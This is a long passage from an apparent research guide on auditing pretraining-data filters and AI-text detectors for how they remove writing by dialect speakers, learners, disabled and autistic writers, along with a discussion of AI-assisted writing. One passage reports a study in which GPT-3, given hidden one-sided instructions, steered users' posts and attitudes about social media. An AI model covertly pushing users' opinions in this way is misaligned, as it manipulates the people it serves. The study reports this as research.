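The team also grouped 100,000 removed pages by their wording. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, and other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned race. The team read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Of these, 22% and 36% respectively were neither sexual nor offensive, including pages about same-sex marriage. Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to catch, but the list also removed discussion of gay people's rights.

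The blocklist removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, so the average removed page was more than three times as long as the average page that stayed. A long text is more likely to contain at least one listed word, which puts memoirs, court judgments and long interviews at particular risk of removal.

The 42% figure needs a caveat because the blocklist removed both real writing and junk, in unknown proportions. For *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English to read C4 pages that the same program had labeled as that dialect. The readers found features of the dialect in only 23% of the pages labeled with more than 90% confidence. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The team also found that omitting the verb "is", as in "he running", was the most common feature of the dialect before the blocklist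 was applied and much rarer afterward.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran C4's list and three other filters on sentences from a 2024 web crawl. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, C4's list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Because these percentages exclude sentences that no filter flagged, they don't show how often the list would remove mentions of either group from the web crawl as a whole.

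Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The team chose many of the sentences because the filters and other safety programs disagreed on them, so the share in ordinary web text could be quite different. In one sentence the students would have kept, the writer praised a lesbian character and a drag queen as the most compelling in a story.

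### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier is trained on texts that people have rated as abusive or harmless, so it also learns the raters' prejudices. Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that hate-speech classifiers over-flag African American English, and Stranisci and colleagues cite their work as evidence that such classifiers reproduce their raters' stereotypes. A rater who does not know the dialect cannot tell whether a word is a stranger's threat or a greeting between friends.

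Newer filters have not solved the problem. Deas and colleagues scored web pages with 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 gave lower average scores to African American English than to the English associated with white Americans. Length may explain part of the gap, because many filters give short pages lower scores and the pages in African American English averaged about 510 words, compared with 785 for the others. The study compared average scores without applying a cutoff, so it does not show how many pages the filters would remove from a developer's data.

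*SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, compares how well a language model predicted each term with the scores that example sentences received from the filters for the model's training data, Dolma. Low quality scores were significantly linked to worse predictions, but toxicity scores had no significant link. A correlation across slang terms is weak evidence of cause, but it is a reason to audit the quality filter as well as the toxicity filter.

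Some developers already use a quality filter in place of a toxicity filter. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose developers applied toxicity classifiers to web text in nine languages but skipped them for two English datasets that a classifier had already selected as educational.

### Quality classifiers

Early quality classifiers scored text by how closely it resembled a chosen set of good texts. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish random web pages from Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this classifier and scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. They used the schools' postcodes and counties to estimate how the average score varied with local conditions.

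Schools in richer, better educated and more urban places scored higher, but each effect was small. A doubling of local house prices raised the score by one point out of 100, as did an increase of 17 points in the percentage of adults with a degree. Together, the effects were larger. A school in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and houses cost $800,000 would score an estimated 12 points or so higher than a school of the same size in an entirely rural county where 20% have degrees and houses cost $100,000. Still, local conditions explained only about 14% of the differences between schools.

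Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and halving the length lowered it by 9. This is a serious defect for data about people's values, because people often make everyday moral judgements in short first-person pieces about family and school. The score also did not measure accuracy, since articles from reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same.

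Lucy and colleagues found similar patterns across website owners' stated occupations. When they kept only the top 10% of pages by their version of GPT-3's filter, 38% of news correspondents' pages survived. When they dropped only the bottom 10%, they lost 33% of home inspectors' pages. A filter trained on Wikipedia alone removed 20% of pages by women who called themselves "momma", twice the overall rate. Contrary to some suspicions, individuals' pages survived slightly more often than organisations' pages, and a country's scores had no significant link with its national income.

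Many newer filters rely on a language model's ratings of pages. According to *SmolLM2* (2025), the makers of FineWeb-Edu, a large English dataset, had a Meta chat model grade pages for educational value and trained a small classifier on the grades. A developer who uses such a filter on pre-AI text still keeps machine writing out, but the model's ratings determine which human writing is kept.

Deas and colleagues put African American English at about 0.03% of pages in FineWeb but 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which is drawn from it. Dividing the second share by the first gives a retention ratio of about 0.03 relative to the average page, which suggests how severe the loss can be. Some of the lost pages were surely lists of search terms, but hardly anything in this variety of English survived, whatever its quality.

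Developers have copied the method in other languages with less checking. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) tested candidate models on 100 texts to choose one to grade Romanian pages. Half of the texts were translated English pages with scores from FineWeb-Edu's classifier. American ideas of what counts as educational may therefore determine which Romanian pages are used to train a model.

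### Removing duplicates

Deduplication programs delete pages that are identical or nearly so. This mostly improves value data, but if 500 people each post the same petition or prayer because they agree with it, the dataset keeps only one copy and no longer shows how many people agreed. Lucy and colleagues did not test deduplication, so their results do not show which groups lose the most from it.

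If a developer deduplicates across many years and keeps the newest copy, a page that Common Crawl saved in 2019 and again in 2024 survives only with the 2024 date, and applying a date cutoff afterwards deletes the text altogether. Applying the cutoff first or keeping the oldest copy avoids this. Bugs can also go unnoticed. Hugging Face (2024) reprocessed 11 crawls in FineWeb after finding a deduplication bug, starting with the snapshot that CC-2021-raw uses.

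### How to audit a filter

An audit compares a sample of pages before and after each filter. CC-2021-raw makes this fairly easy because each row includes the name of the Common Crawl file the page came from and the page's identifier in that file. An auditor can download the original file and list every page the maker dropped.

The sample has to contain enough pages from small groups. Pages that the dialect program assigned to African American English made up 0.11% of C4 before the blocklist, so a random sample of 100,000 pages would contain about 110. A retention rate of 60% measured on 110 pages has a margin of error of plus or minus 9 points. If the auditor searches a larger pool and takes 1,000 pages from each group, the margin falls to 3 points. The auditor can also sort the same sample by topic and by the country on a site's "about" page. A test of a language filter needs to start from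 a different sample, such as pages from websites known to come from Lagos or Manila, because a sample chosen by another language identifier repeats that program's mistakes.

Retention rates alone can mislead, so someone has to read both the kept and the dropped pages. Suppose a filter keeps 600 of 1,000 pages labelled as African American English, and readers find that 300 of the 400 dropped pages and 100 of the 600 kept pages are spam. The filter then kept 500 of the 600 genuine pages, or 83%, rather than the 60% that the raw counts suggest. If 300 of the 600 kept pages had been spam and 100 of the dropped ones, the filter would have kept only 50% of the genuine pages.

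The auditor should ask readers questions they can agree on. In the study by Deas and colleagues, native speakers agreed fairly well on whether a person had written a page (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement) and better on whether it contained African American English (0.75). Their agreement was only 0.19 on whether a text was appropriate for a model to write, and no better than chance on whether it promoted a stereotype. If an audit asked whether dropped pages were "harmful", the answers would mostly depend on who the readers were.

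Simple rules also need checking, because they can remove far more than the classifiers do. C4 started with 1.1 billion English pages. Rules on length, punctuation and the like cut these to 395 million, and the blocklist removed only 30 million more. One rule deletes every line that does not end in a punctuation mark, which would remove most poems and much of what young people write to each other.

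### The case for filtering and ways to lose less

Unfiltered web text contains a lot of junk. Three of the ten sample rows from CC-2021-raw look like spam, including a page about a vitamin supplement in Dubai whose web address refers to barberry plants. A person could not learn anyone's values from these three rows. Blocklists also do some of what their makers intend. Deas and colleagues found that text in African American English was more often inappropriate or stereotyped without the blocklist than with it.

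Filtering also improves test scores. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports that adding either of two quality classifiers to the filtering of Arabic training text improved models' results across ten tests. The stricter classifier, which kept 137 billion words instead of 171 billion, gave the best results. But which data looks better depends on the test. In *SmolLM2*, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on exam questions, while one trained on DCLM, a dataset with more conversational text, did better on common-sense tests. A mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM nearly matched the better dataset on both. None of these tests measures whether a model knows what people in rural Alabama or Manila think is fair.

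Of the gentler options, removing the blocklist has the clearest measured result. Deas and colleagues count 59% more pages labelled as African American English in C4 without the blocklist, though the whole dataset is only 8% larger. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using such lists at all. The extra pages include more offensive text, which a developer can later label or train the model not to imitate.

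Another option is to delete bad lines instead of whole pages. For *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), researchers had a chatbot label lines of web text and trained a classifier on its labels. Small models trained on the cleaned text scored higher on a test of choosing the likeliest ending to a passage, with up to 25% less data. Removing spam and menus this way would save a blog post that shares a page with advertisements. But if the classifier also removed swearing or dialect, it would cut the writer's own words out of the middle of an argument, and researchers could not tell this from the higher test scores.

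Labelling pages for quality instead of deleting them lets later users choose what to filter out. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes OSCAR 22.01, which takes this approach with the same late-2021 crawl as CC-2021-raw. OSCAR 22.01 also has a separate 12-gigabyte set of pages that each contain several languages, which CC-2021-raw's rule tends to discard. It identifies adult content with a list of websites instead of a list of words. This avoids flagging medical pages for their vocabulary, but it can flag everything posted on a social network that the list includes.

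For value data, a developer can combine these options by using a filter that targets spam instead of one that favours text resembling an encyclopaedia, keeping mixed-language pages in their own set, and storing every score with the text. Someone who later finds that a filter rejected too much writing by home inspectors or teenagers can then change its threshold without going back to the original crawl.

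## Checking whose own writing AI-text detectors reject

Text from after the cutoff has to pass one more filter if the developer uses an AI-text detector to exclude machine writing. Groups with little pre-AI text, such as people born after 2004 and speakers of languages that came online late, depend on newer text for most of their representation in a dataset, so they could lose the most from a detector's mistakes. A false positive occurs when a detector labels text that a person wrote unaided as machine-written. Text that a chatbot helped to write is a separate problem, because the detector is right that a machine was involved. If a detector's false positive rate for a group is 10%, the group's retention rate is 90%.

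### How detectors score a text

The oldest detectors rely on word-probability statistics. The detector runs a language model over the text and records the probability that the model gave to each word before reaching it. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so a text full of likely words resembles a chatbot's. The usual summary is perplexity. For a text of *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is:

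perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives the words of a four-word sentence the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word were one of four equally likely choices. A writer with a smaller vocabulary might replace the last word with a more common one of probability 1/2, and the perplexity would fall to 2.8. A writer who made a grammar mistake might instead change one of the middle words to a form of probability 1/1,024, and the perplexity would rise to 16. People writing in a second language do both, so their perplexity can be lower or higher than a native speaker's.

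Perplexity also depends on the subject and the kind of text. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) measured its logarithm, which they call entropy, in Czech. Human writing averaged 3.3 in a general corpus of news, fiction and non-fiction but only 2.4 on Wikipedia, not far above the 2.1 for GPT-4o's imitations of the general corpus. A detector that used a single threshold for all text would therefore flag many human-written encyclopaedia articles as possibly AI-written.

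Other detectors use comparisons to cancel out the effect of the subject. Binoculars uses two related models, and divides the text's perplexity under one model by a measure of how surprising the other model's predictions are to the first. An obscure subject raises both numbers and leaves their ratio about the same. Fast-DetectGPT compares the probability of the words in the text with the probability of the words a model would have produced at the same points. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, call such detectors "zero-shot" because they need no training on labelled examples, and point out that a writer's proficiency may still affect the scores.

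The remaining detectors are trained classifiers. They learn whatever features separate texts labelled as human from texts labelled as machine-written, including irrelevant ones. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, trained classifiers on Kazakh text in which the machine passages were shorter than the human ones, with a median of 153 words against 175. One classifier wrongly flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages, but 24.4% when Ozaman cut passages to their first 50 words. A classifier that Al Ali and colleagues trained classified 71.6% of Czech children's essays as human, but only 42.4% after the team replaced the non-breaking spaces in the files with ordinary ones.

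### The 2023 test of English learners' essays

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) made the problem widely known in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones as AI-generated. (These are the published averages as quoted by Al Ali and colleagues. The preprint has 61.2% and 5.2%.) All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91, so a developer who rejected any text flagged by any detector would have kept only two of them.

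The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others. To test whether word choice was the cause, the team asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more native, and the average false positive rate fell to 11.8%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, their rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. The second result is weaker evidence, because a chatbot had rewritten the American essays, so flagging them was not clearly a mistake. A developer using these detectors would have rejected most of the TOEFL students' own essays and accepted most of the versions that ChatGPT had edited.

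The two groups differed in age and topic as well as first language, and one wrote for a language exam while the other wrote for American school assessments. Liang and colleagues describe their samples as small and note that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. They found the same tendency in 1,574 papers from a 2023 machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, though the difference was only just significant. However, an author's address is a rough guide to language. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) makes this objection to another study, which treated American affiliation as a sign of native English, because many scientists in the United States grew up elsewhere.

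A systematic review, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, gives similar figures for six experiments, with a median false positive rate of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native ones. But the median doesn't show how much detectors differ, and they differed very widely in tests from 2026.

### Czech essays, academic English and Kazakh

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech with 450 essays by learners and 450 by native-speaking schoolchildren. The learners' essays had higher entropy than the schoolchildren's (3.48 against 3.19), the opposite of the English result. The team attributes this to Czech grammar, which gives learners more chances to make mistakes. They also tested a simple word-count classifier, a larger neural one and Plagramme, a commercial detector, and found no systematic bias against learners.

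Even so, two of the detectors often flagged human writing. The word-count classifier flagged 80.2% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, and the neural one flagged about a third of both learners' and children's essays. Plagramme flagged only 2% of the learners' essays and 1% of the children's. But with about 100 essays from each group, the study could easily have missed a gap of a few points. The sample of proficient learners had only 29 essays, mostly by speakers of other Slavic languages, who may write Czech quite differently from, say, Vietnamese speakers.

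Park and colleagues tested 13 detectors on a much larger collection, from a firm that edits English manuscripts for non-native speakers. About 105,000 date from 2018 to 2022, so almost none can contain chatbot text. Most are academic papers or application essays. The table shows how many of the unedited manuscripts the detectors wrongly flagged.

| Type of detector | Detectors | Manuscripts flagged |
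|---|---|---|
| Word-probability statistics | Log-rank, log-likelihood, entropy, GLTR | 99.8% to 100% |
| Comparisons between models | Binoculars, DetectLLM-LRR, DiVeye, BiScope | 0.0% to 0.6% |
| Comparisons between models | LastDE+, Fast-DetectGPT | 19.9%, 25.2% |
| Trained classifiers | MAGE, RADAR, RoBERTa | 16.7%, 88.3%, 93.1% |

The extreme rates partly reflect the method. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, but a statistic such as a word's average rank has no natural midpoint, so the conversion may have produced the rates near 100%. The rates near zero are hard to interpret because the study had no machine-written texts, and a detector that labels everything human would also score 0%. The study also had no native writers for comparison, so the table shows how unreliable some detectors are on this kind of writing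 but not whether they are biased.

The collection does include a version of each manuscript corrected by a native-speaking editor, so comparing the two versions holds the author and subject constant. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered MAGE's from 16.7% to 7.6%. Hiring an editor would therefore make a researcher's paper more likely to pass a filter based on MAGE and less likely to pass one based on Fast-DetectGPT.

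Most detectors have had little testing outside English. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (Agrahari, Kumar and Singh, 2026) lists 22 earlier collections of text for testing detectors, nine of which contain only English. Ozaman built one for Kazakh from Wikipedia, news sites, general web pages and student essays, using only passages shown to predate ChatGPT. Five popular detectors trained on English text wrongly flagged between 0% and 81.4% of its 1,530 human test passages as machine-written. The detector that flagged no human passages also flagged no machine passages. The one that flagged 81.4% of human passages flagged only 52.2% of the main set of machine passages, so using it to filter a dataset that was half human and half machine would leave one that was 72% machine-written.

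A final check of 52 of Ozaman's "human" passages found only 33 sound. Most of the others were broken text or read like machine translation. These bad passages don't explain all of the detectors' errors, because the worst detector flagged 28 of the 33 sound ones.

A detector's threshold can matter as much as its design. The classifier that flagged 7.6% of human passages flagged only 0.8% after Ozaman reset its threshold using 391 other human passages in Kazakh. It still caught 98.8% of machine passages from the chatbots it had trained on, but only 47.1% of those from KazLLM, a model built in Kazakhstan. With their thresholds reset to flag only 1% of a sample of human text, none of the five English-trained detectors caught more than 1.3% of machine text.

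### Dialect, school essays and autism forums

Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, compared four open detectors across 41 groups of writers and kinds of text. They work at Superhuman, which makes the writing assistant Grammarly. They report recall instead of false positive rates, and their discussion implies that recall is the share of human texts classified as human. If so, Desklib, the most accurate of the four on school essays, correctly classified 77% of essays by American pupils still learning English and 85% of those by other pupils, a retention ratio of 0.91.

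The results for race depend on the kind of writing. All four detectors recognised Black pupils' school essays as human at least as often as white pupils' (87% against 86% for Desklib). But three of the four did clearly worse on short texts in African American English than on short texts in standard American English. Desklib recognised 20% of the former and 35% of the latter. The detectors might therefore reject Black pupils' posts to friends more often than white pupils', even though they did not do so for essays in the English that schools expect. Desklib did worse still on sentences full of young people's slang, recognising 12% of them against 41% of their standard English equivalents. The low percentages are partly due to the texts being very short, and no developer should apply a detector to single sentences.

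Older bloggers fared worse than younger ones. Desklib recognised 92% of teenagers' posts as human-written, compared with 80% of posts by people in their forties. But the blogs are about twenty years old, so those teenagers are now in their thirties or forties, and the result is weak evidence of how detectors treat today's teenagers.

Some autistic people report that teachers and colleagues have mistaken their writing for a chatbot's. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran 59,947 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to spot text from GPT-2. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from 13 forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from 12 general forums. After adjustment for length, perplexity and other features, the odds of being flagged were 25% higher for posts from the autism forums, a statistically significant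 difference. When the researchers cut the posts to exactly 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%.

Chambers and Kelley inferred who was autistic from the forum they posted in, and they describe the groups only as "likely-autistic" and "general-Reddit". Autistic people also post in general forums and relatives post in autism forums, so the groups overlap and the true gap may be larger than measured. Some posts date from after ChatGPT's release and may contain machine text, which could widen or narrow the gap. Low perplexity does not seem to explain the gap, since posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity on average. The results also can't be used to judge newer detectors.

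### Commercial detectors

Developers of large datasets may well buy a detector, but Park, Ozaman and Basu tested only detectors that anyone can download. Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme, a commercial detector, on the English essays from 2023. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The TOEFL rate is far below the 2023 average, and below the 48% flagged by the best of the seven detectors. The gap between the groups is still large, and entropy did not explain it, because Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with the essays' entropy. The researchers chose Plagramme because it did well on their documents, so other commercial detectors may do worse.

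Detector makers' own figures are more reassuring. According to Chambers and Kelley, Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, reported after the 2023 study that its false positives differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts below its 300-word minimum. Pangram had a perfect score on longer texts in the tests by Dolezal's team, but a detector can classify all 20 human samples in a length band correctly and still have an actual false positive rate of up to 14%. The team did not compare native speakers with learners.

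Many languages have no reputable commercial detector. Ozaman found that Turnitin, GPTZero, Copyleaks, Originality.ai and Pangram do not list Kazakh as a supported language, although another vendor advertises Kazakh detection with false positives "reduced to 1%".

### What a biased detector does to a dataset

The effect of filtering on a dataset depends on how many of each group's texts the detector rejects. The table applies four pairs of measured rejection rates to a hypothetical dataset in which the first group wrote 20% of the texts before filtering.

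| Test | First group's texts kept | Other group's texts kept | Ratio | First group's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven detectors, TOEFL and American essays (2023) | 38.7% | 94.9% | 0.41 | 9.3% |
| Plagramme, same essays | 76.9% | 100% | 0.77 | 16.1% |
| Plagramme, Czech learners and children | 98% | 99% | 0.99 | 19.8% |
| 2019 detector, autism and general forums | 98.1% | 98.5% | 0.996 | 19.9% |

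The bias in the last row is statistically significant, but it hardly changes the dataset. Significance means that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, and with enough texts even a tiny gap is significant. If the 60,000 Reddit posts had split evenly between the two groups, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.1 points, and the 0.4-point gap would be almost four times that. With 500 posts in each group, the standard error would be 0.8 points, and the same gap would not be significant.

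If *a* is the false positive rate for one group and *b* the rate for everyone else, the retention ratio is (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). For a given *a*, the ratio is lowest when *b* is zero, at 1 − *a*. A detector that wrongly flags at most 2% of any group's texts therefore cannot push the ratio below 0.98, even if all its mistakes fall on one group. Autistic writers face 25% higher odds of a false flag, which matters to a student accused of cheating, but the absolute rates matter more for auditing a dataset.

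The effect is small because the error rate is low, and that rate may not hold for other text. A detector from the same 2019 OpenAI release flagged 11.8% of Ozaman's Kazakh passages and 93.1% of Park's manuscripts. Part of the difference may come from how Park's team converted the scores, but a developer can't assume that a rate measured on Reddit applies elsewhere.

The way a developer applies the detector can also magnify a small bias. Suppose a developer splits each person's writing into 50 passages and drops the person entirely if the detector flags any of them. If mistakes are independent, 38% of writers remain at a false positive rate of 1.9% and 47% at 1.5%. The ratio between the shares kept falls from 0.996 for passages to 0.82 for writers. But people have consistent styles, so the mistakes probably fall repeatedly on the same few writers. Fewer people would then be dropped, but those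 few could disappear from the dataset even if the developer removed only the flagged passages. Chambers and Kelley used one post per author, so their data cannot show whether this happens.

### Testing a detector on dated text

Before adopting a detector, a developer can measure most of this by running the detector on text that demonstrably predates ChatGPT. Apart from machine translation and a little output from earlier models, everything it flags there is a false positive.

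1. Collect text with a date that someone other than the author can confirm. Ozaman used a Wikipedia copy from May 2022 and pages that Common Crawl had saved before 30 November 2022. A native speaker should read a sample, to find out how much of it is broken or machine-translated.

2. Match the test text to the text the filter will process. Forum posts need a test on forum posts, in the same language and of similar length. The developer should also cut some texts to 100 and 50 words, because several detectors make many more mistakes on short passages.

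3. Sort the texts into groups by what authors or platforms have stated about first language, age or disability, and leave the rest as "unknown". Forum membership, as in the Reddit study, is acceptable if the results name it as the basis.

4. Set the threshold on one part of the text and measure errors on another part, with different topics and authors in each. Ozaman chose the threshold that flagged 1% of 391 human passages. Because the sample was small, the true rate at such a threshold could be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%. With 4,000 passages, the range would be roughly 0.7% to 1.3%.

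5. Measure the false positive rate for each group, with its margin of error, and work out the retention ratios. If a detector flags 2 of 100 texts, its true rate for the group could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. If it flags 20 of 1,000, the range is about 1.2% to 3.1%. The developer should decide what ratio is acceptable, for example 0.95, before seeing the results.

6. Run the detector on machine text of the same kind, including text from chatbots made for the language in question. Otherwise a detector that never flags anything would pass with a perfect score. If no threshold meets the limit on false positives and still catches most machine text, the detector is unsuitable for that kind of text.

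7. Repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the detector, and treat the result as a minimum for newer writing. A detector's makers may have trained it on the same old web pages, which would make it look more accurate than it is. People may also have picked up habits from chatbots since 2022. Plagramme flagged 4% of Czech thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021 and 11% of those from 2023 to 2025, and nobody knows how much of the increase is real use of AI.

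8. List the groups that the test could not cover. People who were children in November 2022 have no adult writing from before that date, so their false positive rate can only come from new writing that they produce under supervision.

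## Checking who is lost when AI-assisted writing is excluded

A developer who discards every text written with a chatbot's help also loses the writers' opinions, and some people rarely write without that help. Excluding AI-assisted text can therefore leave some groups underrepresented, even with a perfect detector. If 60% of one group's new texts involve a chatbot, compared with 30% of everyone else's, the developer keeps 40% of that group's texts and 70% of the rest. The group's retention rate is then 0.57 times that of everyone else.

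### Six versions of one opinion

A hypothetical Brazilian care worker in Ireland has a view about who should look after old people. The table shows what she might publish with different kinds of help.

| Help | What she publishes | What is still hers |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Town should pay neighbour who help my mother, not only care home. Neighbour know her. Maybe some neighbour steal, I dont know." | Everything |
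| Spelling and grammar | "The town should pay the neighbour who helps my mother, not only the care home. The neighbour knows her. Maybe some neighbours steal, I don't know." | Everything |
| Translation from Portuguese | "The council ought to pay the woman next door who looks after my mother, and not just the care home, because she knows her. Some neighbours might steal, though. I'm not sure." | The claim, the reason and the doubt |
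| Rewording | "Councils should pay neighbours who care for older people, because they offer a personal connection that care homes cannot." | The claim and the reason |
| Drafting from the note "pay neighbours too" | "Paying neighbours would reduce loneliness, strengthen communities and ease pressure on public budgets." | The claim |
| Full generation from the request "write about elderly care" | "Home care and residential care both have advantages, and the right choice depends on the family." | The topic |

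Her claim survives every kind of AI help except full generation, provided she read the text and agreed with it. Her doubt is lost with much less help, when the program rewords her sentences. The share of machine-written words is a poor guide to how much of her opinion remains. The translation preserves more of it than the reworded version does, even though she chose none of the English words. A developer could use the draft from her note to learn which policies people favour, but not why they favour them.

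### Who writes with help

Second-language writers are probably the largest group lost. Roughly three in four English speakers learned it as an additional language. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which Indian writers who had an autocomplete tool took 53% of their text from it, compared with 42% for Americans.

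Dyslexia, which makes reading and spelling difficult, affects perhaps 5% to 10% of people. Many dyslexic writers used spell-checkers long before 2022, and chatbots can now reword whole sentences for them. Some autistic adults ask a chatbot how a message will come across or ask it to soften the tone. Detectors may also wrongly flag what they write without a chatbot, as the study of Reddit forums suggested.

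People with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, may know what they think but be unable to find the words. A program that turns keywords such as "neighbour, money, mother" into a sentence gives them a way to publish an opinion. People with severe motor impairments may type with their eyes or a single switch, often at fewer than 15 words a minute, and their communication devices predict the next word to save effort. The physicist Stephen Hawking wrote with word-prediction software for decades before ChatGPT, so a cutoff at its 2022 release keeps his books. A developer who rejects all later text written with prediction would hold disabled writers to a stricter rule after 2022 than before.

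Reliance on AI also varies with how hard people find writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which students who enjoyed writing added their own thinking to a chatbot's text, while those who struggled were more likely to adopt it wholesale.

An auditor can estimate how much of a group's writing is AI-assisted without judging any single text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) describes a method based on words that are much more common in machine text. In peer reviews for a 2024 machine-learning conference, "meticulous" became 34.7 times as likely to appear in a sentence. Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 50 of every 1,000 machine sentences. If it appears in 6 of every 1,000 sentences in a collection, about 10% of the sentences are probably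 machine-written, because 1 + 0.1 × 49 ≈ 6. The method combines many such words.

Liang found AI-assisted content in consumer complaints, job postings and press releases, and the rate in complaints differed between places and demographic groups. Removing assisted complaints would therefore change the mix of places and groups in the data. Complaints matter for value data because people use them to say what a company did wrong. Liang also reports that proofreading alone cannot explain the rise in AI-assisted text in conference reviews, so some reviewers must have had more substantial help.

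### Whether the help changes the text or the writer

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad. Separate judges then labelled each sentence. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The average opinion in the posts moved by half a standard deviation.

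The writers' own attitudes also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, less than half the shift in the posts. The survey came soon after the writing, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted. Jakesch and colleagues also deliberately made the assistant strongly one-sided, unlike most commercial tools.

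If AI assistance shifts the opinion in a post more than it shifts the writer's own opinion, the post misrepresents the writer's view, and excluding it removes an error. But if the writer's opinion has shifted too, their later unaided writing may carry the same influence, which a filter for AI-assisted text won't catch.

Interviews give some idea of what people would have written without the tool. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, had 19 people write with the same kind of assistant and then talk through a replay of the session. One agreed with the assistant that social media is harmful but would probably have given a different reason. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits but accepted the assistant's criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Writers generally felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, but they could not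 choose which ideas the assistant showed them.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had four times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in words they typed themselves. The suggestions may not have caused all of the difference, because the assistant continued whatever the person had started. Someone already writing about bullying would have seen more suggestions about bullying. The randomly assigned groups are better evidence, and they also wrote about different topics depending on which assistant they had.

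Ordinary suggestions can also change what people write. Agarwal's team asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to e-mail a boss asking for leave. Some of them received suggestions from GPT-4o, which had no instruction to favour any culture. The average text similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. The significance test treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent, though only 118 people wrote them, so it overstates the certainty. But a program that guessed each writer's country also did worse on assisted essays (83.5% correct, against 90.6%). Indian writing moved more towards American writing than the reverse.

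Most of the Indian writers still seem to have written about their own preferences. The tool always suggested Christmas first, yet only 5 of the 36 Indians with suggestions chose it, compared with 3 of the 24 without. More was lost in the details of the essays. Essays about Diwali written without help described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while assisted ones described lights, gifts and family warmth. Training data made up of the assisted essays would show that Indians love Diwali but leave out much of its religious meaning. Agarwal and colleagues did not measure whether the writers' attitudes changed.

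Similar distortions appear with newer models and larger samples. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 1,501 British adults wrote about political proposals. A chatbot then wrote a version from the writer's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph, and the writer could edit the result. More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which were AI-assisted. On 100-point scales, the assisted writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, and expressed 3.7 points less anger. Across 20 such scales, the average change was 10.5 points when the chatbot had only the rating and 4.8 when it rewrote a full paragraph.

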